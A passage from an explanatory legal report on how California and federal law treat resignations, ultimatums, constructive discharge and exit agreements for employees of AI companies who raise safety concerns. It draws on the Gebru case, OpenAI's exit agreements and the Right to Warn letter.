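Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. But when an employee has threatened to leave, or has left under pressure, the two sides may disagree about who ended the job. This matters because a retaliation claim requires an adverse action, and a worker who resigned voluntarily has usually not suffered one. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, describes a discrimination case in which the court said that forcing an employee to quit is also an adverse action.

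An employee who resigns voluntarily can still sue over earlier retaliation, such as a demotion for making a protected report. But she generally cannot recover the salary and equity she would have earned by staying, which are usually her largest loss.

### How Timnit Gebru left Google

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she, four Google colleagues and some outside researchers wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review (2020) called research on these models core to Google's business. Google asked her to withdraw the paper, according to Fortune (2020).

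*The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, published by the newsletter Platformer, reproduces two internal emails that give opposing accounts of the review. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers found that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers, and had heard nothing of substance from the policy side for two months. A week before her holiday, her manager's manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. When she asked who had objected and why,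 she learned that her manager could read her a confidential document but not say who had contributed to it.

Gebru then emailed her conditions for staying. According to Dean, she required Google to identify everyone he and a colleague had consulted and to share their exact feedback. If Google refused, she would leave and "work on an end date". Platformer did not publish that email, so outsiders know its wording mainly from Dean's summary and Gebru's own statements.

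Gebru also emailed an internal list called Brain Women and Allies. Dean wrote that hundreds of staff received this email in the same week that Google ended her employment. She told the list's members to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". She complained that only about 14% of the people her organisation had hired that year were women, and suggested looking for ways to put pressure on Google from outside.

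On 2 December Google replied that it would not meet Gebru's conditions and was accepting her resignation. In a part of the reply that Gebru posted on Twitter, a manager wrote that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed because her message to the list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Her employment ended that day. Gebru said she had not resigned. According to VentureBeat, she said Google had told her direct reports that it had accepted a resignation she never offered. The next day, Dean told staff that Google accepted and respected "her decision to resign". By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition denouncing what they regarded as her dismissal.

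Mitchell's exit was more clearly a dismissal. In January 2021 Google locked her account after she reportedly used a script to search her own emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. It fired her on 19 February, saying that she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. She could easily have shown an adverse action, but Google would have relied on cases like *O'Day*, in which an employee lost protection because of how he gathered his evidence.

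Neither woman is publicly known to have sued Google over her departure, so no court has decided whether Gebru resigned.

### When a condition becomes a resignation

"I will leave unless you do this" can be a notice of resignation that takes effect if the employer refuses. The employer may then refuse and treat the worker as having resigned, because those are the terms she proposed. But people also say this to bargain or to predict what they will do later. In that case the employer has no resignation to accept, and if it ends the job, it has fired her.

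In *Kelley v. California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board* (2014), the California Court of Appeal had to distinguish a resignation from a forced departure. Stephanie Kelley, the marketing director of the cosmetics company Merle Norman, had gone on stress leave after accusing the company of retaliating against her for reporting sexual harassment. Before she returned, her lawyer asked for a written job description, a statement of her goals, confirmation of her pay and duties, an answer about Christmas holidays, and a written assurance that nobody would retaliate. Merle Norman replied that these were unacceptable conditions and ended her employment. It then opposed her claim for unemployment benefits, arguing that she had in effect quit.

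The court disagreed. Kelley's lawyer had never written that Kelley would stay away if the company refused. The lawyer had pressed for an earlier return date than the company wanted, because Kelley needed the money. Merle Norman could have asked whether Kelley was coming back, or waited to see. The judges compared the emails to poker and held that the company "could not simply declare itself the winner" without finding out whether Kelley was bluffing. A demand amounts to quitting only if the worker unequivocally makes it a condition of staying, the employer has no obligation to meet it, and the worker reasonably knows that she will lose her job over it.

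Google had a better argument than Merle Norman. If Dean's summary is accurate, Gebru made staying conditional on her demands, and no law obviously required Google to name its reviewers. But her offer to work on an end date suggests that she expected to talk again before leaving. Google could have refused the conditions and asked her for a date. Instead it ended her job at once and cited her message to the list, which could be a reason to fire her but isn't evidence that she had resigned. On this evidence, she had probably offered to leave later, and Google fired her before she could.

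That explanation could have hurt Google in court if the law protected any of the complaints in her message to the list, because Google had put in writing that the message influenced its decision to end her employment that day.

Ruth has a better case than Gebru on this point. Ruth wrote only that she did not see how she could stay if the chatbot launched unchanged. If the company cut off her access before launching it, the event that might have made her leave had not happened.

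### Moving the leaving date forward

An at-will employer can send a worker home as soon as she gives notice. Whether she has still resigned is a question that often comes up in claims for unemployment benefits, and the California EDD guide collects decisions of the state's appeals board on this and related problems:

| What happened | How the board classified it |
|---|---|
| A worker gave notice on 24 October for 15 November. The employer let her work, and paid her, only until 31 October. | Discharge |
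| A worker gave notice on 21 December for the end of the month. The employer ended the work on 26 December but paid wages to the end of the month. | Resignation |
| A worker resigned with effect from whenever the employer found a replacement. After she missed three days, the employer told her not to come back because it would cover her work. | Resignation |
| A worker gave notice on 8 June for 24 June and tried to withdraw it on 22 June, when her supervisor was about to choose a replacement. | Resignation |
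| A worker too ill to say when she could return agreed with her employer that leaving might be best. | Mutual agreement |

The worker who offered to stay until her employer found a replacement made a kind of conditional resignation, and the board held her to it. But she had already decided to leave and only the date depended on her employer, whereas Gebru's decision to leave depended on Google's answer.

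The first two decisions depend on whether the worker lost wages by leaving early. That test is hard to apply to Gebru, because nobody had chosen a departure date for Google to pay her up to. It also doesn't count unvested stock, which an employee of an AI company can lose by leaving early. Suppose Ruth gives notice for 30 June, and $200,000 of her stock is due to vest on 15 June. The company ends her job on 1 June but pays her salary for the whole month. She has lost no salary, so the company can argue that she simply resigned. In a retaliation case, she could argue that moving the date was itself an adverse action, because the prospect of losing that much stock might well stop a colleague from reporting a problem. She would then have a claim for the stock, but probably not for the salary she would have earned after June, since she had chosen to give that up.

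### Why the benefit rules do not decide a retaliation claim

In California, an employee who wins unemployment benefits cannot use that decision to prove in a later lawsuit that her employer fired her. Under *Unemployment Insurance Code section 1960*, a finding made in proceedings before the appeals board does not bind a court in a later case between the worker and the employer, and neither side may use it as evidence there. The rule also protects workers who lose their benefits claims. In *Mahon v. Safeco Title Ins. Co* (1988), an employer argued that a ruling on benefits governed the merits of a worker's wrongful discharge claim. The California Court of Appeal held that section 1960 barred this argument.

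The section covers findings in proceedings before the board, but a benefits dispute can also reach a civil court. The law firm Weintraub uses a case like Kelley's as a warning in *Traps for Employers in Routine Unemployment and Workers Comp Proceedings*, because the court that heard the dispute over her benefits made its own findings.

There are also good reasons not to apply the benefit rules in retaliation cases. Benefits law presumes that a worker did not quit without good cause, and the employer must prove otherwise. A worker who sues for retaliation has no such presumption about how she left, and must prove the adverse action herself. Benefits law can also go against a worker whom the employer plainly fired, because it treats some firings as a "constructive quit", for example when a truck driver loses his licence for drunk driving and his employer has no other work for him. The EDD guide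 notes that this is still a discharge as far as the worker and the employer are concerned. So if a company persuaded the EDD that Ruth's ultimatum was a constructive quit, it would have shown that she should not receive benefits, but not that she left voluntarily.

*Kelley* isn't binding in a retaliation case, but it is still useful because a judge interpreting an ultimatum may find its reasoning sensible.

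### Constructive discharge

An employee who resigned can still have a claim if the resignation was a constructive discharge, which the law treats as a firing because conditions had become intolerable. Without this doctrine, a company could avoid liability by making a critic miserable until she left.

California's test for forced resignations comes from the state supreme court's decision in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch, Inc.* (1994). James Turner worked for the brewer Anheuser-Busch and complained in 1984 that colleagues were breaking alcohol laws and company policies. His later reviews were mostly good, but in December 1988 he was rated "needs improvement", and he resigned six days later. He argued that the company had driven him out for complaining.

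The court held that an employee must prove that the employer intentionally created or knowingly permitted conditions so intolerable that a reasonable employer would realise that a reasonable person in her position would be compelled to resign. She cannot simply "quit and sue". Neither a single poor review nor a demotion with a pay cut is enough by itself. Turner had also admitted that he thought the company was preparing to fire him and that his chances in court would be better if he left first. The court called his resignation "voluntary and strategic".

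Employees who leave an AI company for reasons of conscience will find this test very hard to meet. Turner's colleagues may well have broken the law, but the court held that working near illegal conduct does not make a job intolerable when nobody asks the employee to take part and the conduct is not especially obnoxious. Someone who resigns because her company is about to release a dangerous model may have an excellent moral reason, but the test is about how bad her own working conditions were. She would have a stronger case if, after she reported her concerns, managers took away her computing access, kept her out of meetings and criticised her work for months, because the court recognised that a continuous pattern of mistreatment can be intolerable.

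A single incident can also be enough if it is grave. The court's examples were a violent crime by the employer against the employee and an ultimatum that she commit a crime. If a manager threatened to fire a safety researcher unless she signed a report to the state that they both knew was false, that threat alone might be enough.

Justice Kennard argued in dissent that requiring the employer to actually know about the conditions would let a company ignore abuse, discourage complaints, and then plead ignorance. The majority replied that employees could prevent this by telling someone in authority, which would also give the company a chance to correct the problem. Under this rule, employees who do not complain can lose their claims. In *Gibson v. Aro* (1995), a jury found that a company had constructively discharged a worker because of his age, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the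 verdict because he had never told the company that he found his working conditions intolerable.

The US Supreme Court set out a similar test for federal law in *Pennsylvania State Police v. Suders* (2004). Nancy Suders, a police communications officer, said that three supervisors had harassed her with obscene talk and gestures for months, and that the force's equal opportunity officer gave her no help. Her superiors then accused her of stealing records and had her handcuffed, photographed and held for questioning. She resigned immediately afterwards. The Court held that she could sue for constructive discharge if a reasonable person in her position would have felt compelled to resign.

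*Sexual Harassment, Constructive Discharge, and Employers' Affirmative Defenses* (Dale, 2004), a report for Congress, explains when an employer can avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment of an employee who quits. The employer must have taken reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment, and the employee must have unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure. The employer loses this defence if the employee quit in reasonable response to an official act, such as a humiliating demotion or an extreme pay cut. An AI researcher whose manager insulted her every day after she complained about biased hiring software would be wise to use the company's complaint procedure before leaving. If she quit because the company had officially moved her to a job she could not bear, it could not rely on her failure to use that procedure.

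Justice Thomas dissented in *Suders* because he would have required proof that the supervisors meant to force the employee out. Neither the federal majority nor the California court required this, but California does require at least that the employer knew of the conditions and let them continue.

An employee who proves constructive discharge is treated as having been fired, but must still prove that the firing was unlawful. Turner would have lost on this ground too, because the bad review came more than four years after his complaints, and the managers who wrote it were not the ones who had received the complaints.

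### A choice between resigning and being fired

Managers who have decided to remove someone often offer to let her resign. According to the EDD guide, employers usually do this so that the worker won't have to report a dismissal to her next employer. She may gladly accept for the same reason, especially in a field as small as AI safety.

California's unemployment benefit rules treat workers who resign to avoid being fired or forced to take a leave of absence as discharged. In one appeal, though, a worker quit for "personal reasons" and later said that she would otherwise have been fired. Her employer had been about to send her a warning letter and begin steps to remove her. Because it had not yet done so, the board held that she had left voluntarily.

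Courts hearing retaliation and discrimination claims are also likely to look for evidence that the employer had already acted, though they usually ask whether the pressure amounted to constructive discharge. In a 2002 case against the University of Chicago Hospitals, a federal appeals court held that an employer can constructively discharge a worker by making clear that it is about to fire her. A vague feeling that a manager wants her gone would not be enough. The employee in that case had returned to find her belongings packed and her office being used for storage.

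The wording of a resignation letter can matter a great deal in a later lawsuit. If Ruth's manager tells her to resign by noon or be fired, and she writes that she is leaving to spend time with her family, the company will show that letter to the jury. She could instead write that she is resigning because her manager told her she would otherwise be fired. That would not prove her claim, but it would avoid giving the company evidence against it.

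### When the time to sue starts

A worker who waits too long to bring a claim can lose even a strong one, and in a forced departure it may be unclear when the time limit began to run. Marvin Green had worked for the US Postal Service for 35 years when he complained that it had denied him a promotion because he was Black. His supervisors then accused him of deliberately delaying the mail, which is a crime. On 16 December 2009 he signed an agreement under which the Postal Service would not pursue charges. He could either retire or move to Wamsutter, Wyoming, a town of 451 people, for much lower pay. He submitted his retirement papers on 9 February 2010, effective 31 March.

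As a federal employee, Green had 45 days to contact an equal opportunity counsellor. He did so on 22 March, 41 days after he submitted the papers but 96 days after he signed the agreement. In *Green v. Brennan* (2016), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 45 days run from the day the employee gives definite notice of resignation. They do not start with the employer's last discriminatory act, because nobody can sue over a forced resignation before resigning, and they do not start on the employee's last day at work. The Court left the lower court to decide whether Green had given notice in December or February.

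Private-sector workers have longer under Title VII, 180 or 300 days depending on the state, but the Court indicated that regulators treat the two deadlines the same way. California's courts are more generous on state-law claims. In *Romano v. Rockwell International* (1996), the California Supreme Court counted the deadline from the day the job actually ended.

A conditional resignation makes it harder to tell when a legal deadline starts. If Ruth's email on the first Monday was a definite notice of resignation, a federal deadline would run from that day. Otherwise, the company fired her a week later, and the deadline would run from then. A careful lawyer would count from the earlier date.

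Resigning also does not revive older claims. Each earlier act, such as a demotion, has its own deadline. Justice Alito pointed out that an employee who misses that deadline, resigns, and then fails to prove that conditions were intolerable could be left with no claim.

### Words spoken in anger

An employee who loses an argument about a launch may say she is quitting and soon regret it, and British law has a developed rule for such cases. In *Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2023), Mr Omar had resigned orally on 19 February 2020 during an altercation with his line manager. By his account, the chief executive told him two days later that the manager could not work with him and asked him to put his resignation in writing, and he agreed. On 23 February he instead wrote to withdraw it, as Hadfield recounts in *When is a resignation not a resignation*,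 explaining that he had spoken in the heat of the moment and suggesting that he move to another office. The employer refused and treated him as having given a month's notice on 19 February.

*Kwik-Fit (GB) Ltd v Lineham* (1992), an older Employment Appeal Tribunal decision, advised employers to allow a reasonable time to pass in "special circumstances", such as words spoken in temper or under extreme pressure. The first tribunal to hear Omar's claim looked for such circumstances and ruled against him. Larter, Fuller and Bell explain in *Heat of the moment resignations* (2023) that this was the wrong test. According to Thompsons' *Intention to resign* (2023), a tribunal must ask in every case whether a reasonable employer would have thought that the worker "really intended" to resign and was "in their right mind" when doing so.

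The tribunal judges whether the worker seemed to mean her resignation at the moment she spoke. Later events count only if they help to show this, as the law firm Freeths notes in *Interpretation of resignation given "in the heat of the moment"*. A worker who meant to resign has still resigned if she changes her mind the next morning. If she obviously did not mean it, she has not resigned, even if her manager hurried to accept. The same rule applies to a manager who shouts "you're fired". The appeal tribunal sent Omar's case back for a fresh hearing because the first tribunal had not settled what happened.

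California has no equally developed rule. Under its benefit rules, an employer may take a clear resignation at face value and refuse to let the worker withdraw it. But refusing in retaliation can be unlawful. In *Porter v. Houma Terrebonne Housing Authority* (2015), a worker in Louisiana gave notice, then complained that the executive director had sexually harassed her, and then asked to withdraw her resignation. The director refused. A federal appeals court held that the refusal could be an adverse action under Title VII, even though she had resigned voluntarily. An AI company that has let other engineers withdraw an angry resignation should therefore have a good reason for refusing an engineer who has since reported a violation.

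### Four versions of Ruth's message

Suppose Ruth discovers that the chatbot lacks the protocol California requires for preventing content about suicide. She reports this to her manager in writing, so section 1102.5 protects her report. A week later nothing has changed, and she writes again.

If she writes "I quit", she has resigned and must prove a constructive discharge under *Turner*. The missing protocol will not be enough, because it endangers users but does not make her own job unbearable. She would need to show how the company treated her after the report, that someone in authority knew how bad things had become, and that her report contributed to that treatment. She will almost certainly lose if the company only ignored her, but she would have a real chance if a manager had ordered her to certify falsely that the protocol existed.

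The employee is in a much better position if she says "I will quit unless you add the protocol." If the company replies that it accepts her resignation, she must first prove that the company ended the job. She can point out that she gave no date and that the company never asked whether she meant it. *Kelley* would also help her, though it would not have helped Gebru. The court's definition of quitting by ultimatum covers only demands that the employer has no obligation to meet, and the law already required this company to add the protocol. She would then have to prove that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company would probably say that it acted on the threat and not on the report, but the two are hard to separate when the threat repeats the report. Its explanation would be more believable if it had also treated three other employees' ultimatums about pay as resignations.

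An employee who has raised ethical concerns might write "Let us discuss a leaving date" because she is tired and wants to leave on decent terms. This is an invitation to negotiate. If the company replies that today is her last day, before the two sides have agreed on anything, she can argue that it fired her. She must still prove that the firing was linked to her report, and she would probably recover less because she had shown that she was willing to leave soon. If they do agree on a date, she has a negotiated exit and no adverse action to sue over, unless she can prove that the company forced her to agree. Any severance agreement she signs may also waive her claims.

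In the last version, Ruth's manager writes to her that the company will treat her as having resigned unless she withdraws the report by Friday. She does not answer, and when she comes to work on Monday, her badge no longer opens the door. An employer normally cannot treat an employee's silence as a resignation just because it said in advance that it would. Ruth was willing to work and the company stopped her, so she should have little trouble proving that it fired her. The ultimatum is also strong evidence of why it did so, because it names her report. She would still need to show that she had reasonable cause to believe the protocol was missing, and the company could try to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

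Her position would be weaker if the ultimatum had been to accept a transfer to another team. She would have to show that the company chose the transfer because of her report, and the reason might not be clear from the message. If she had stayed at home on Monday without contacting the company, it could argue that she had abandoned a job that was still open. Under the California EDD rules, a worker who leaves while work is available has quit.

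## Agreements signed on joining and on leaving

When an engineer like Ruth joins an AI company, she typically promises to keep its information confidential, often agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and receives equity under a plan with its own rules. If she and the company later agree on a leaving date, the company will probably send her a severance agreement. It may offer her money in return for a release, which could prevent her from suing, and a non-disparagement clause, which could limit what she can say in public.

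The agreements employees sign when they join or leave an AI company can rarely stop them from reporting a suspected violation to a regulator, but can often stop them from telling a journalist about it.

### Confidentiality

An employee who has signed a confidentiality clause can still bring a retaliation claim, but breaching the clause can weaken that claim. An engineer who sends internal documents to a newspaper gives her company a lawful reason to fire her and perhaps grounds to sue her for damages. The duty of confidentiality usually continues after she leaves, but it does not stop her from using public information to criticise the company.

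Several laws protect reports to the government despite such a clause. Section 1102.5(a) of the California Labor Code, as printed in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), forbids an employer to make or enforce any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents an employee from making the reports the section protects. The subsection does not mention contracts. A standard form that every employee signs looks very much like a policy, but a company could argue that an agreement it negotiated with one person is not. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees at frontier developers by also forbidding contracts that prevent protected reports.

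Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code (govinfo, 2021) gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she later sues for retaliation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court if she files it under seal. The statute also requires employers to give notice of the immunity in any confidentiality agreement with an employee. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal trade-secret statute.

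According to National Law Review, the immunity apparently does not extend to other claims, such as breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that senior staff in particular owe their employer. An engineer would therefore be wise to show the documents to a lawyer first and let the lawyer decide what the agency needs.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies, so it covers most AI start-ups. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. The SEC did not claim that the agreements had silenced anyone. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an employee cannot sue under it.

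All of these protections except SB 53's depend on a suspected violation of law. So the federal immunity does not cover an engineer who reveals a trade secret while telling an agency about a dangerous but legal product.

### Non-disparagement

A non-disparagement clause usually restricts much more speech than defamation law does. A company suing for defamation must prove that a statement was false. But a true statement that makes the company look bad can breach a typical non-disparagement clause, even if it only repeats what a newspaper has published.

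California's Silenced No More Act limits these clauses in agreements signed since January 2022. A severance agreement cannot prohibit a worker from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause must contain a sentence preserving this right. The company must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to do so. Unlike the laws on confidential reports, the Act lets her speak to anyone, including a journalist.

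The Act's protection is less certain for complaints about a product. If a chatbot lacks the suicide-prevention protocol that California requires, an employee can argue that her employer is acting unlawfully and that the Act lets her discuss it. The company might reply that the words "in the workplace" limit the Act to the treatment of workers. The definition's reference to "any other conduct" supports the employee, but she would be taking a risk by speaking.

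The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 is narrower. It stops companies from enforcing non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, but only if the worker signed the clause before the dispute arose. It therefore covers contracts signed on joining but usually not severance agreements.

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered severance to 11 workers it was letting go, on condition that they keep the agreement confidential and not disparage the hospital. The Board held that merely offering such broad terms was unlawful, because they would discourage workers from discussing working conditions or helping the Board. A federal appeals court enforced the Board's order in 2024 on narrower grounds, without endorsing its change in the law, and in 2025 the Board's acting general counsel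 withdrew the guidance that had interpreted the decision broadly. Neither step overruled the decision, but the Board often reverses such precedents when its majority changes, so a worker would need to check that it still stands before relying on it. The decision does not cover supervisors, and it is little help to someone who wants to criticise a product.

| Law | What a company may not do | Whom the worker can tell |
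|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5(a) | Keep a policy that stops employees reporting suspected violations | Agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Win a trade-secret claim over a confidential report of a suspected violation | Government officials, a lawyer |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Impede reports of possible securities violations | The SEC |
| Silenced No More Act | Use a severance agreement to hide unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone, including the press |
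| Speak Out Act | Enforce a gagging clause signed before a dispute over sexual harassment or assault | Anyone, including the press |
| *McLaren Macomb* | Offer non-supervisors severance terms that broadly forbid criticism | Co-workers, the Board, often the public |

### Equity and the OpenAI exit agreements

A company has more power over a departing employee if it can take back what she has already earned. From at least 2017 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement, and for several years it threatened to take back their vested (already earned) equity if they didn't sign.

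*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses. The employee promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". Breaking these promises would make her liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit. The post interpreted another clause, on interfering with OpenAI's relationships, as a ban on almost anything that might hurt its business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause was only meant to stop people from taking those relationships for themselves, and the post's writers accepted that he might be right.

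The threat to equity came from documents that employees had signed earlier, which required a departing employee to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose her units, OpenAI's form of equity. The release contained the promise of lifelong silence as well as the waiver of legal claims that many people would expect. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed the terms, found that the company had given some people only seven days to sign.

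OpenAI could also let employees keep their equity but prevent them from selling it. Because the company was private, employees could normally sell their units only at sales it organised, and it could decide who took part. According to Piper, when some employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI warned that it might exclude them from future sales. An employee who can never sell her units may be no better off than one whose units have been cancelled.

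The secrecy clause made the other terms more effective, because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI had no complaints or had signed the agreement. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, including some who had gone on to work in AI policy or in testing AI models for safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign an exit agreement when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He had worked there for two years, mainly on governance and forecasting, and left because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. The following month a LessWrong user, simeon_c, suggested that donors compensate him for whatever he had lost. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, and that he had wanted to remain able to criticise the company. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million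 to $2 million, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

By refusing, Kokotajlo avoided a new duty, but he pointed out that he still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined. He could say that he had lost trust in the company, but not publish the internal information that had led him to this view.

### OpenAI's reversal

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024, and by her account OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a statement, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

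A second Vox report made this hard to believe. Business Insider describes one of the documents Vox published, which is dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman. The incorporation papers he signed gave the company its power over vested equity. A chief executive may sign a long legal document without noticing every clause, so the signature does not prove he knew. But another senior executive had signed the exit agreements, and OpenAI was still sending them out in late April 2024, although it later said it had noticed the problem in February. In a 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

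On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep the equity he had expected to lose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to remove the clause from its exit paperwork and to release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

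The reversal left some practical problems. One former employee, whose email from OpenAI released him from the non-disparagement clause but not from the secrecy clause, realised he still could not say he had been under either. OpenAI gave him permission when he asked, but others may never have asked. Another former employee noticed that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, and wondered whether an informal email had legal force. In its May letter, OpenAI also did not promise that everyone could take part in future equity sales, though in June it reportedly agreed to let former staff sell on the same terms as current staff.

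No court has ruled on whether the agreements were valid. A contract normally requires each side to give something new, and the employees could have argued that OpenAI was offering them only what they already owned. OpenAI could have replied that the earlier documents let employees keep their units only if they signed a release. A former employee who had signed wrote on LessWrong that, according to recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, but few people would risk most of their savings to test that in court.

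### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* revealed that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyers' press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
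- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements had to stay confidential, even though they themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the awards that Congress created to encourage reporting.

Giving up the right to a whistleblower award could cost an employee a great deal of money. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012. An employee who has given up her award still takes the career risk of reporting but loses the main financial reason to do it.

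The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their rights. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains that the complaint relied on the rule against impeding reports. The lawyers also cited the trade-secret immunity and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to Whistleblower Network News. No SEC action on the complaint has become public.

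OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy already protected reports to any government agency. A spokesperson told the Press Herald (2024) that the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and had since updated its documents. Members of Congress asked Altman, in a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024), which document governs if the employee handbook and a signed agreement conflict. If the handbook allows reports to any agency but the contract requires the company's consent first, a cautious employee will probably obey the contract, because the company could sue her for breaching it.

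Even a complete victory at the SEC would have protected only reports about securities. Rule 21F-17 would not have protected an employee who wanted to warn another agency that a model could help someone make a weapon, unless OpenAI had also misled investors about that risk.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for broader freedom in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Hilton. The other six were anonymous, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge.

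The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be causing the problem. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
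- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most controversial because it would sometimes allow an employee to break a confidentiality agreement. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. After a disagreement, the company and the employee would each have good reason not to let the other decide.

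Two of the signatories asked lawmakers for less. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) supported SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill that the governor later vetoed. They praised it for balancing safety against intellectual property by protecting only disclosures to government officials. Most of the laws passed or proposed since then set the same limit.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the signatories of the Right to Warn letter offered few details, though it recognised that confidentiality agreements might explain this. It also complained that Kokotajlo had made only one specific allegation in the press, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied the allegation but later reversed its position, as the letter from Warren's office recounts.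 This is some evidence that the signatories knew more than they could prove in public, though one confirmed incident doesn't show that the rest of their concerns were justified.

### What companies have changed since

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI warns that the promise not to retaliate may be voluntary and not legally binding. OpenAI has kept its exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements and repeated it in a letter to senators reported by NDTV (2024).

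Anthropic had used similar clauses in its standard severance agreements. After a public discussion in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. He also wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

Other companies have disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, scores AI companies on whether they state that their agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. In the January 2026 scores that AIWI reports, Anthropic received 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google each received 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received zero because they had published no such assurance. A company that scored zero does not necessarily silence its staff, but a job applicant can't rule that out from public documents.

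Most of these changes are promises that a company can withdraw. Bullock and Arnold note that OpenAI's reversal did not change the law that had let the company propose the agreements, and that other AI developers could propose similar ones. They favour the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act partly because it bans contractual waivers.

The end of non-disparagement clauses may also matter less than it seems. The former OpenAI employee who doubted that the agreement was enforceable, and who had gone on to work at METR, wrote that confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle to criticism, because observations from inside a company are usually confidential anyway. A ban on contract terms also would not remove the informal pressure she mentioned, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there.

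### Arbitration

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. The hearing is usually closed, each side can demand fewer documents from the other, and a court can rarely correct the arbitrator's mistakes. An employee who agreed to arbitration when she joined can still bring a retaliation claim, but she may lose her best chance to see the company's records and make them public.

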